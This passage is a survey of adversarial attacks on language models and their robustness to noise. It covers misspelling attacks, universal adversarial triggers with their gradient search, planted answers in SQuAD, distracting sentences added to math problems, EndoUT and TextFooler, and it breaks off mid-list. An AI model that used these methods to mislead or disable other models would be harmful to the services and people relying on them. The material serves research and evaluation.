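The attack formula comes from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), which tested every allowed single edit against BERT on film reviews. The attacker could swap two letters, drop or add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard, but only inside words of at least four letters. A typist could make any of these mistakes by accident, but choosing the most damaging one for each review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

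Pruthi and colleagues defend the classifier with a second network that guesses the intended words before the text reaches it. This raised accuracy under the attack to 75%, but a network that guessed more words correctly did not always give better protection. Suppose one network turns all ten misspellings of a word into the same "unknown" symbol, while another restores eight and turns the other two into two different wrong words. The second network makes fewer errors, but it gives the attacker two wrong words to choose from. The first gives him only the "unknown" symbol, which may not change the label. Pruthi and colleagues define a network's sensitivity as the number of different outputs an attacker can produce, divided by the number of misspellings he tries. For ordinary typos, the error rate matters more than sensitivity, which matters mainly when someone is choosing among the misspellings.

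### Scrambled letters and real spelling mistakes in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems on text full of errors. They call the noisy texts adversarial examples, but they made them without consulting any model, so the texts are benign noise. They took transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech and created four kinds of synthetic noise:

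- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word, so that "noise" becomes "nosie".
- Middle random shuffles all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe").
- Fully random shuffles the whole word ("iones").
- Keyboard typo replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

The natural errors were real misspellings from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners. These misspellings replaced every word in the transcripts for which one was available. The table gives BLEU scores for charCNN, a system that builds each word's vector from its characters.

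| Noise | Words altered | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.54 | 34.79 |
| Swap | Every word of four or more letters | 10.52 | 9.25 |
| Keyboard typo | Every word | 8.26 | 6.40 |
| Fully random | Every word | 1.71 | 1.02 |
| Natural errors | About 40% | 17.42 | 14.02 |

In French, shuffling the middle letters did about as much damage as a single swap, with a score of 9.71. Two other systems, which read characters or pieces of words, did even worse on synthetic noise.

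Nobody chose these errors to mislead a model, but they were far more frequent than in ordinary writing, since few people misspell every word. The table also can't show that natural errors are easier to translate than keyboard typos, because more than half the words in the natural condition had no error.

Random flips in every word hurt Ebrahimi's translation systems nearly as much as gradient-guided ones, because that much noise leaves little for an attacker to add. The difference between noise and an attack is clearest when both can change very little of the text.

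It is also less certain that a human could read the noisiest texts. Belinkov and Bisk gave one scrambled German passage to a native speaker, who translated it without trouble, while all three systems failed. But that passage mostly kept the first and last letters of each word in place, and many readers probably couldn't get through a whole page of words like "iones".

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used the same kind of natural errors in smaller amounts. Their German system, trained on clean text, scored 34.20 on text without errors. It lost 1.5 points when 2.4% of the words had errors, 6.3 points when 9.7% did, and 21.7 points when 39.4% did. The severe losses that Belinkov and Bisk found therefore depend heavily on how many words contain errors.

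### What training on noise repaired

Correcting the errors with a spelling checker helped only a little. Belinkov and Bisk ran the texts with natural errors through Google's checker and accepted its first suggestion each time. Google Translate's score on German, which the errors had reduced from 38.7 to 18.6, rose to 25.0. The Czech translation got slightly worse, because the checker often offered many forms of a word and its first choice was wrong.

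They had more success training charCNN on noisy text. Each row of the table is a copy of the German system with different training.

| Training text | Clean test | Fully random | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| Fully random | 33.65 | 33.56 | 3.00 | 14.47 |
| Keyboard typo | 32.87 | 1.16 | 33.28 | 13.88 |
| Natural errors | 25.79 | 0.93 | 4.80 | 34.59 |
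| Mixture of these three noises | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one kind of noise restored almost all of the performance lost to that kind but barely helped with the others. BiDAF had behaved much the same way after training on AddSent. Training on the mixture worked for every kind of noise in the table, but it lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

But the mixture's result on natural errors may be inflated, because the same list of misspellings supplied the errors for both training and testing. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with about 2.5 misspellings each, so the system could learn many of those misspellings as if they were extra vocabulary. The copy trained only on natural errors even translated misspelled text much better than clean text.

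Synthetic noise did not prepare the system for real mistakes, probably because the two contain different kinds of errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% reflected how words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. None of their four types of synthetic noise removes letters.

Karpukhin and colleagues added random deletions and insertions to swaps and substitutions, and left 60% of the training words clean. On the German text with the most natural errors, this raised the score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering half of the loss the errors had caused, and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.67. Deletions helped most. Their system never trained on the real misspellings, so its result is better evidence of a general improvement than Belinkov and Bisk's higher score of 31.60.

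The same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts, where misspellings are not especially common. Much of the difficulty there comes from slang, new names and short forms such as "catho" for "catholique", which a system that copes with typos can still mishandle.

### Wikipedia revisions in SQuAD passages

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, avoided unrealistically dense noise by using whole paragraphs as Wikipedia's editors had left them. They compared neighbouring versions in the edit history of each article behind SQuAD's development set to find changes to the paragraphs that SQuAD uses. They replaced a SQuAD passage with its edited version only if the reference answers to at least one question still appeared in it. The edits range from corrected grammar and added detail to vandalism.

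In a test of 16 encoder models (BERT and its relatives) trained on SQuAD, undesigned noise lowered F1 by at most 1.0% on the original SQuAD and 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest drop on any group of questions was 3.06%, for one model on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0. The AddSent attack had cut the average F1 of older models by more than half on the same kind of passage.

Routine edits are mostly harmless because they tend to miss the sentence containing the answer. Wu and colleagues compared 384 cases in which an edit made at least one model fail with 384 in which every model stayed correct. The answer sentence was unchanged in only 34.5% of the failures on answerable questions, compared with 71.5% of the other cases. The type of edit made little difference, and vandalism sometimes helped a model answer correctly. An attacker, unlike an ordinary editor, has a reason to target the answer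 sentence.

Annotators checked 210 of the failures and judged that a person could still find the right answer in 86% of them. That is fairly high for edits that nobody had screened for meaning, but about one failure in seven may not be a model error.

Wu and colleagues next searched the edit histories for as many passages as possible that caused errors in the encoder models, then tested larger models on them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the 234 questions from the original SQuAD, a relative loss of 7.79%. On the SQuAD 2.0 questions, the loss was 6.22%, and some small open models lost far more. Errors found on one kind of model therefore carried over to another, as they had with AddSent's examples.

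These larger drops no longer measure the effect of ordinary noise. Every edit was natural, but the researchers chose the edits because models failed on them. This selection is a form of attack in which the allowed changes come from Wikipedia's edit history. Invalid examples may also contribute to the drops. GPT-4o lost a net 17 answers on the first set. If one in seven questions were invalid there too, that would be about 33, enough to account for the entire loss.

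On other datasets, the average loss across 13 language models was 3.9% for yes-or-no questions and 22.2% for DROP, where many answers require counting or arithmetic. An edit that corrects a number could change the right answer to such a question. The annotators' figure of 86% comes from SQuAD 2.0, so it doesn't measure how often edits changed the right answer in DROP.

Training on other Wikipedia revisions helped DistilBERT, the weakest encoder, most. On the harder questions from the original SQuAD, it cut DistilBERT's relative loss from 32.4% to 18.2%. Part of that improvement came from the model's F1 on the unedited passages falling from 70.5 to 63.4. DeBERTa-large's loss fell from 15.2% to 11.2%, and its score on the unedited passages hardly changed. Training on synthetic errors also helped, sometimes more than training on real edits, contrary to what Belinkov and Bisk had found for translation.

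### Typos, spacing and rewording in prompts

Large language models are trained on a great deal of badly spelled text, but small changes to their input can still lower their accuracy. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied 15 kinds of small change to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points of accuracy two commercial models from 2025 lost, from starting scores of 78.64 and 73.97.

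| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.28 | 9.32 |
| Missing function words such as "of" | 4.56 | 8.34 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.49 | 4.50 |
| Merged words | 1.92 | 3.78 |
| Split words | 1.90 | 3.55 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.19 | 3.68 |
| Average of these six | 3.23 | 5.53 |
| Quotation marks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Most damaging type of paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

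As in the translation tests, the noise is heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of receiving a typo by default. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one letter in only one word in ten, yet GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with reasoning switched on. The larger drop with reasoning is surprising because reasoning had helped the same model ignore irrelevant rules, but the test used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two settings is uncertain.

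Some of that loss may also come from invalid examples. Errors in numbers caused most of the failures on arithmetic problems, and a reader can easily correct "expkains" but not a wrong digit. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by keeping typos out of equations. They also had GPT-5 check 2,400 examples of the riskiest changes, and it found only five that had lost something needed for the answer. However, GPT-5's judgments matched those of human experts only 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged almost nothing, the experts probably rejected about 6% of the examples, which could explain much of a five-point drop.

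Formatting changes did the most damage to small open models. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average from 43.5% to 21.9%. The lower score is about what guessing would achieve, so the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form. The damage can also depend on what the model has to produce. On a set of programming problems, word-level changes reduced Qwen-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied split words such as "numbe r" from the prompt into its program, where they are errors.

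Paraphrases were less harmful, and some open models did slightly better on the reworded questions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. By contrast, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found drops of 6 to 10 points when two seven-billion-parameter models each answered school science questions that the other had reworded. These small models sometimes added or left out information, which would make a question harder or change its answer. Paraphrase quality may therefore explain much of the difference between the two studies.

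Small changes also affect comparisons between models. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark, applied one kind of change, and found a different order in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the disruption, because two models with nearly equal scores can easily trade places. For typos, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 means no change. This is about what three swaps between neighbours in a list of six would produce.

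To separate hard questions from unstable answers, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of a model's results into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

$Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the prompt. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in only two of the four. The average scores for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance among versions is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and two thirds of it comes from the wording.

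On the real benchmarks, this share was about half for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The share depends on which changes the researchers include, and because they ran each version only once, it also reflects any random variation between runs.

### When harmless variants become a search

Brittlebench's worst word-level drops are 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 for GPT-5, while the average drops are 3.23 and 5.53. None of the six variants was designed to fool a model, but picking the worst of them is already a weak form of the search an attacker runs. A user who makes ordinary mistakes should expect a drop closer to the average, and even that only if half the words contain typos or the spacing is as irregular as in the test.

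The search would be much stronger if it chose the worst variant separately for each question. If each of six variants independently spoils 5% of the correct answers, using any one of them for every question spoils only 5%, but an attacker who picks the worst variant for each question spoils about 26%. For the same reason, Jia and Liang's human readers seemed worse at AddSent than they were.

A steady average can hide this opportunity, as it did when random pseudo-words preceded each question given to GPT-5.5. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a library of 68 small text changes and tests some of them on science questions. Swapping in commonly confused words left each model's accuracy almost unchanged. About fifty of each model's answers did change, but the new correct answers offset the new errors.

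### What each kind of test is for

Anyone running a public service needs to know how often ordinary messages cause errors. If typos cause one error per thousand messages, a million messages will produce 1,000 errors. That may be acceptable for sorting news but not for medical advice. The test should use the kinds of noise found in users' messages and the particular model the service runs. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests and found that Qwen2-7B, the most accurate on clean text, lost almost nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm. Larger models are often less affected by noise. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos changed 16.0% of the decisions of a model with 0.8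 billion parameters but only 6.0% of those of a model with nine billion.

Testing a spam filter's security requires an attack, not just a sample of typical misspellings, because a spammer needs only one version of a message that gets through and can then send it to everyone. The test should give the attacker the same access and number of queries that a real one would have. In the worked example, an attacker limited to ten random tries would succeed about 1% of the time, while one with 3,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

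Both kinds of test can also help explain a model's errors. According to *Adv-BERT* (2020), typos harm BERT most when they fall on informative words, which helps explain why a random typo usually matters little. Zhu and colleagues compared misspellings with inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen a prompt but leave its words intact. The fillers did almost no harm, so length alone could not explain the accuracy lost to misspellings. The misspellings had split familiar words into unusual tokens. In one small experiment, replacing those tokens' vectors with ones for nearby clean tokens recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy.

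A good result on noise does not imply a good result under attack, as the classifier with 19 weak points in 19,000 shows. A good result under attack guarantees a good result on noise only if the attack searches every allowed change and those changes include all the noise that users produce. In that case, average accuracy on the noise can't be lower than accuracy under attack. Few attacks meet both conditions. For two edits, Pruthi and colleagues fixed the most promising first edit and searched only for the second, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than what they measured. Their attacker also never changed the first or last letter of a word, so a model could resist every edit it was allowed to make and still fail on a learner's misspelling, such as the "Tud" for "Tut" that Belinkov and Bisk's German learners wrote.

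## Wallace et al. 2019: one trigger that works on almost any input

HotFlip, Charmer and AddAny run a new search for every text they attack. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead searched once for a universal adversarial trigger, a short string of words that misleads a model when placed in front of almost any text. The search needs white-box access, but anyone can use the finished trigger without access to the model.

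### From one text to a whole dataset

A targeted attack on a single review changes that review until the loss for a chosen wrong label is low. A trigger has to do this for many reviews at once, so Wallace and colleagues minimise the expected loss over a whole dataset:

$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ J(t \oplus x, \, \tilde{y}) \big]$$

Here $x$ is a text from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $t \oplus x$ is that text with the trigger $t$ in front, $\tilde{y}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and $J$ is the loss. If the attacker wants positive reviews to be classified as negative, $\mathcal{D}$ contains only positive reviews and $\tilde{y}$ is "negative". A word that affects only one prediction hardly lowers the average loss, so the search tends to select words that work on many texts.

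The researchers searched for triggers on one part of the data and tested them on another, so a success means that the trigger works on texts that were not used in the search.

### How the search finds three words

Against a sentiment classifier, the search begins by putting "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews. A forward and a backward pass give the slopes of the loss for each number in the trigger words' vectors, and the search averages these slopes over the batch. For position $i$ of the trigger, call the averaged gradient $\bar{g}_i$ and the current word's vector $e_i$. The estimated change in loss from using a word with vector $e'$ instead is a dot product:

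$$(e' - e_i)^{\top} \, \bar{g}_i$$

This applies HotFlip's flip estimate to whole words, but the attacker now looks for the lowest value because the loss is computed for the label he wants the model to predict.

Real word vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the averaged gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the vector for "the" is (0.1, 0.3). If "zoning" has the vector (−0.9, 0.5), the difference is (−1.0, 0.2) and the estimate is −0.64. If "film" has the vector (0.2, 0.1), the estimate is +0.10. These estimates suggest that replacing "the" with "zoning" would make a negative label more likely, while replacing it with "film" would make that label slightly less likely.

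Because the estimates are rough, the search takes the 20 words that score best for a position and runs the classifier on the batch with each one to get the true loss. It keeps the best word and moves to the next position, so three positions take 60 runs. It repeats this on further batches until the trigger stops changing. Testing several candidates instead of trusting the top estimate greatly improved the results.

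Beam search made little or no difference for classifiers, so the sentiment search keeps only one trigger at each step. It did help on SQuAD, where the search keeps five. Searches from different starting strings reached about the same loss, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

### Three words in front of a film review

Wallace and colleagues banned a list of sentiment words from the triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would change its meaning. The search then found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. For negative reviews it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", which cut accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

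The choice of "comedy" has an obvious explanation, unlike that of "zoning". In the student project *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied the same reviews and found that "comedy" was one of the three most frequent words in positive ones, after removing words such as "film" that are common everywhere. The word expresses no opinion, but a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of a positive review.

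Their project also shows how much the ban on sentiment words matters. Without it, the same search found "sucks lifeless lifeless", which left only 8.6% of positive reviews correctly classified. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging ones was nearly as effective, leaving 11.3% correct, and writing "bad bad bad" left 37.8%. Such words are easy to find, and a classifier may well be right to respond to them.

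### One word in front of a hypothesis

The second classification task was natural language inference. Each example in the SNLI collection has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model predicts how they are related. If the premise is "A woman is playing a guitar on stage", then "A woman is making music" must be true (entailment), "The woman is asleep" must be false (contradiction), and "The woman is famous" could be either (neutral).

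Wallace and colleagues used the averaged gradients of two models to search for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis. The table shows results for one of the models.

| Correct label | Word added | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.46% | 0.15% | Contradiction (99.43%) |
| Entailment | championship | 89.46% | 0.06% | Neutral (98.40%) |
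| Neutral | nobody | 79.71% | 8.45% | Contradiction (91.54%) |
| Contradiction | impress | 84.80% | 63.79% | Neutral (35.99%) |

The words worked just as well on a third model that the search had not used. "Nobody" cut its accuracy on entailment examples from 90.88% to 0.50%.

To explain this, the researchers measured how strongly each word in the hypotheses is associated with each label, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

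$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\, p(c)}$$

The fraction compares how often word $w$ and label $c$ occur together with how often they would by chance. If a third of the data is contradictions, a word spread evenly over the labels has a PMI of 0, and a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI, probably because people who have to write a false sentence often use a negation. A model trained on this data can therefore often predict the label without the premise.

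Wallace and colleagues also found effective triggers without a search, by picking the words with the highest pointwise mutual information with the contradiction label. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" reduced accuracy on entailment examples to between 1% and 4%.

The attack was much less effective on contradiction examples. Wallace et al. suggest this is because models associate entailment with a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words, and a fixed trigger can't repeat the words of unseen premises.

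These figures are weaker evidence of model errors than they look, because some of the altered hypotheses are not valid examples. Another trigger, "sad", changed the predictions for 94.19% of entailment examples to neutral. But "Sad people are outdoors" doesn't follow from the premise that people are outdoors, so "neutral" would be the right answer. "Nobody people are outdoors" has no clear meaning. Arockiaraj and colleagues found that even "spaghetti", which they picked by hand, cut accuracy on entailment examples from 91.0% to 19.6%, but adding that word does introduce something the premise probably didn't mention. Wallace and colleagues report no test with human readers, so the 99.43% can't be treated as an error rate, although the PMI results are good evidence that the models rely on single words.

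### Planting an answer in a SQuAD paragraph

On SQuAD, the attacker first chooses a false answer, and the search then finds the words to put around it. The complete trigger, about ten words long, goes in front of the paragraph. Each type of question has its own trigger. The one for "who" questions is "how ] ] there donald trump ; who who did".

The table shows how often each reader returned exactly the planted answer. The percentages cover all questions of a type, including those the reader would have got wrong anyway, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The search for triggers used only BiDAF. QANet has a different design, and the last two readers are versions of BiDAF with different word vectors. One uses ELMo vectors, which depend on a word's context, and the other uses vectors built from characters.

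| Questions | Planted answer | BiDAF, answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | QANet | ELMo reader | Character reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155) | to kill american people | 0.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who (1,109) | donald trump | 13.8% | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When (713) | january 2014 | 28.6% | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where (478) | new york | 16.9% | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

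The words around the planted answer clearly matter on BiDAF, but some of the trigger's apparent transfer to other models comes from the answer itself. The date "january 2014" alone misled QANet on 19.2% of "when" questions and the ELMo reader on 26.5%, so the rest of the trigger added only 1.6 and 4.9 points.

Searching against two copies of BiDAF at once produced new triggers for "who", "when" and "where". These succeeded more often than the first triggers in seven of the nine tests on other readers, and the "where" trigger's success rate on the ELMo reader rose from 5.9% to 30.7%. The new triggers succeeded less often on the original BiDAF, so the first ones had partly exploited the quirks of one trained network.

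The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 72% of "why" questions, which comes from a later experiment on the ELMo reader. The full trigger, "why how ; known because : to kill american people", worked on 49.7% of the questions. Wallace and colleagues then deleted words from it and queried the ELMo reader to find the most effective shortened version. Without "known" and two punctuation marks, the trigger worked on 72.9%, or about 113 of the 155 questions. Deleting any word made it less effective on BiDAF.

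The 72% is therefore the best result across four question types and four readers, with a trigger adjusted to that reader. It shows how much an attacker can gain from a few queries to the target after transferring a trigger. The same trimming raised the "where" trigger's success rate from 30.7% to 51.3%, but the "who" trigger's only from 7.3% to 9.5%.

### What the triggers reveal about the readers

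The planted answer can change while the rest of the trigger stays the same. With "jeff dean" in place of "donald trump", and similar replacements for the other types, BiDAF still returned the planted answer for between 40.8% and 49.2% of the questions. The rest of the trigger seems to work with almost any phrase of the right type.

The reason the words surrounding the answer are effective is less clear than it was for SNLI. "Because" has the highest PMI of any word that comes just before the answer to a "why" question, but "how", in the same trigger, never occurs there. When the researchers built triggers at random from the ten words with the highest PMI, the best of twenty attempts did only slightly better than the bare answer for "who", "when" and "where", and failed on every "why" question. Word order also matters, but more for some question types than others. Shuffling the surrounding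 words reduced the "why" trigger's success from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, but the "where" trigger's only from 42.9% to 34.8%.

Wallace and colleagues also cut every question down to its question word. Given only "who?", "when?" or "where?", BiDAF chose the planted answer every time, and given only "why?", it did so 96.0% of the time. A bare "who?" has no single right answer, so these choices aren't mistakes, but they show how strongly BiDAF favors the trigger over every name in the paragraph. With the full question, the other words made BiDAF choose a different answer about half the time.

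AddSent copies most of those other words into its distractor. A trigger has to work for questions its author has never seen, so it can match only the question word and the answer type. BiDAF relied on both kinds of cue, and each attack exploits one of them.

### Triggers that sound like English

Readers would probably notice that "zoning tapping fiennes" is nonsense, and a simple filter for rare words would catch it. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, point out that its three words have an average frequency of 14 in the collection of film reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. However, the filter might also catch genuine reviews that mention an actor called Fiennes.

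They therefore looked for triggers that read more like English. Their method uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search follows the gradient back through the classifier and the generator to adjust these numbers, instead of replacing words one at a time. It keeps the numbers close to their starting values, because unusual numbers make the generator produce nonsense. The researchers ran the search from 256 starting points and chose the trigger that best balanced damage to the classifier with fluency, which they measured using the language model GPT-2.

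The trigger "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. An eight-word trigger from the older method cut it to 15.5%, so making the trigger fluent weakened the attack somewhat. The triggers also transferred to a BERT classifier, lowering its accuracy by 13.9 points on positive reviews and 51.2 points on negative ones.

Crowdworkers judged 44% of the texts with these triggers natural. This was higher than the 23% for the older triggers but well below the 83% for unaltered text.

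Song and colleagues asked whether the texts looked natural, but not which label was correct. Fluent triggers can make this omission more serious, because a reader can ignore gibberish, while a fluent phrase is more likely to mean something and so change the correct label. On SNLI, putting "some black women taking the photo last month" before the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment examples to zero. But if the premise mentions neither women nor a photo, a reader who takes the phrase seriously should also reject entailment.

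Arockiaraj and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They accepted only triggers with common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found unlikely, but they did not ban sentiment words. One resulting trigger was "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The phrase is good English, but it adds a negative opinion to a favourable review, so a classifier that takes it into account isn't making an error.

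Wallace et al. also tried adversarial training. Over 100 rounds, they searched for new triggers and retrained the classifier on reviews that contained them. Accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, with no loss on ordinary reviews. But because the triggers for negative reviews were words of praise, such as "wondrously radiant vitality", the classifier may partly have learned to discount praise at the start of a review.

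### Cats and mathematics problems

A trigger that is a complete, harmless sentence would be hard to filter and easy for a person to ignore. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for such sentences to add after mathematics problems. They use the same sentence for every problem, whereas the irrelevant facts in tests such as GSM-DC vary from problem to problem.

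Their search is black-box. GPT-4o adds text to a problem, the language model DeepSeek V3 tries to solve it, and a third model judges the answer. GPT-4o revises its addition up to 20 times. The search uses DeepSeek V3 in place of the real target, DeepSeek R1, because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which makes it slow and expensive to attack directly.

The search made DeepSeek V3 fail on 574 of 1,618 problems it had previously solved, and R1 also got 114 of these altered problems wrong. The researchers then checked the successes by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and that the model made a genuine error on about 80% of those. By these figures, roughly 55 of the 114 were valid successes, about half of what an automatic count would have reported.

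From these, they extracted three sentences that don't depend on the problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The table shows how many times more often each model was wrong with such a sentence than without one.

| Sentence added | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7× | 1.94× |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0× | 1.24× |
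| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0× | 1.24× |
| Any of the three | 3.0× | 2.83× |

The sentence about cats, which gave the paper its title, had no measurable effect on R1. According to the abstract, it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but the table doesn't support this for either model. Press coverage repeated the abstract's stronger claim. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that phrases like this one tripled the error rate.

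R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the attack had three chances at each problem, because it counted as a success if any of the three sentences led to an error. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run and errors fell on problems at random, three runs without any trigger would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of problems. Errors probably cluster on the harder problems, which would make that 4.4% lower, but a fair comparison would have given the unaltered problems three chances too. The numbers are also small, since 4.5% of 225 problems is about ten.

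The question about 175 is the most effective on R1, and it isn't really irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. R1 correctly answered 61 to a geometry problem without the question. When the question was added, R1 reached a contradiction in its working, wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175", and answered 175. The question is similar to the planted answers on SQuAD, and a student who was stuck might also take it as a hint.

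The sentences also seemed to make answers longer. More than a quarter of the answers from R1 and OpenAI's o1 were over one and a half times their original length. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how much the length varies when a model solves the same problem twice, so it is unclear how much of the increase the triggers caused.

### Triggers for large language models in 2026

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, report far larger losses. Their method, EndoUT, finds a phrase of up to 32 tokens for each model and adds it to the end of every prompt. Unlike the 2019 search, EndoUT's search doesn't aim for a wrong output chosen by the attacker or average over a dataset.

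EndoUT instead starts from an ordinary instruction $u$ and records the token $\hat{y}$ that the model is most likely to begin its reply with. It then scores a phrase $z$ by how much less likely that token becomes once the phrase follows the instruction:

$$r(z; u) = \log p(\hat{y} \mid u) - \log p(\hat{y} \mid u \oplus z)$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. A small language model proposes the phrases and learns from the scores to propose more disruptive ones. EndoUT goes through nearly 15,000 instructions and keeps the phrase with the highest score, even though it has tested that phrase on only one instruction.

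Wu and colleagues tested the chosen phrases on nine benchmarks that they hadn't used in the search. Scores fell by an average of 40.2 points across four open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The drop ranged from 20.5 points for Llama 3.1 to 66.5 for Qwen2.5. All 20 of the highest-scoring phrases for each model lowered its average score, so the results don't depend on a single phrase.

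In the same tests, triggers made with the 2019 method did no harm, changing performance by an average of +0.4 points. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those triggers were placed before the prompt, where EndoUT's phrases lowered performance by only 25.1 points. Other researchers had meanwhile used related gradient searches to attack the safety training of chat models, and phrases from one of these searches lowered performance by 24.3 points in these tests.

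Three annotators examined 250 failures per model and found that the models failed in quite different ways. Qwen mostly broke off after a very short reply (88.0%), Mistral wrote at length about something else (96.8%), and Gemma often gave its answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read (62.8%). Only Llama mainly gave well-formed but wrong answers (61.2%). Much of the 40-point loss therefore comes from models that stopped doing the task rather than from wrong answers.

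These phrases may or may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense, depending on their wording, which Wu and colleagues plan to share only with vetted researchers. If a phrase amounts to a request for a one-word reply, a model that gives one is following its prompt, as a person might. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker who wants to disable a service, but it matters for judging how well the models read.

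The loss also depends heavily on which model proposes the phrases. When a small Llama model proposed them, the average loss was 11.6 points instead of 40.2, so a search that finds only weak triggers is poor evidence that a model is safe from them.

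## TextFooler: replacing words with synonyms, and whether the meaning survives

An attacker can also replace words in a review with synonyms instead of adding a trigger, hoping that readers will still see the same opinion. HotFlip's heavily restricted version of this attack succeeded only 2% of the time. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, overturned 87% of BERT's correct predictions on similar film reviews. Researchers have argued ever since about how many of the new predictions were mistakes, because some of the rewritten reviews no longer have the same meaning.

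### How TextFooler picks its words

TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels. It begins by deleting each word of the text in turn. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability of the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. The importance of the word is the drop in that probability:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

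If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. With only two labels, this doubles the score and moves the word up the list.

The attack then works down the list, skipping very common words such as "the" and "when" to protect the grammar. It treats each remaining word as follows:

1. It looks up as many as 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
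2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the earlier text, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It drops candidates that change these numbers too much.
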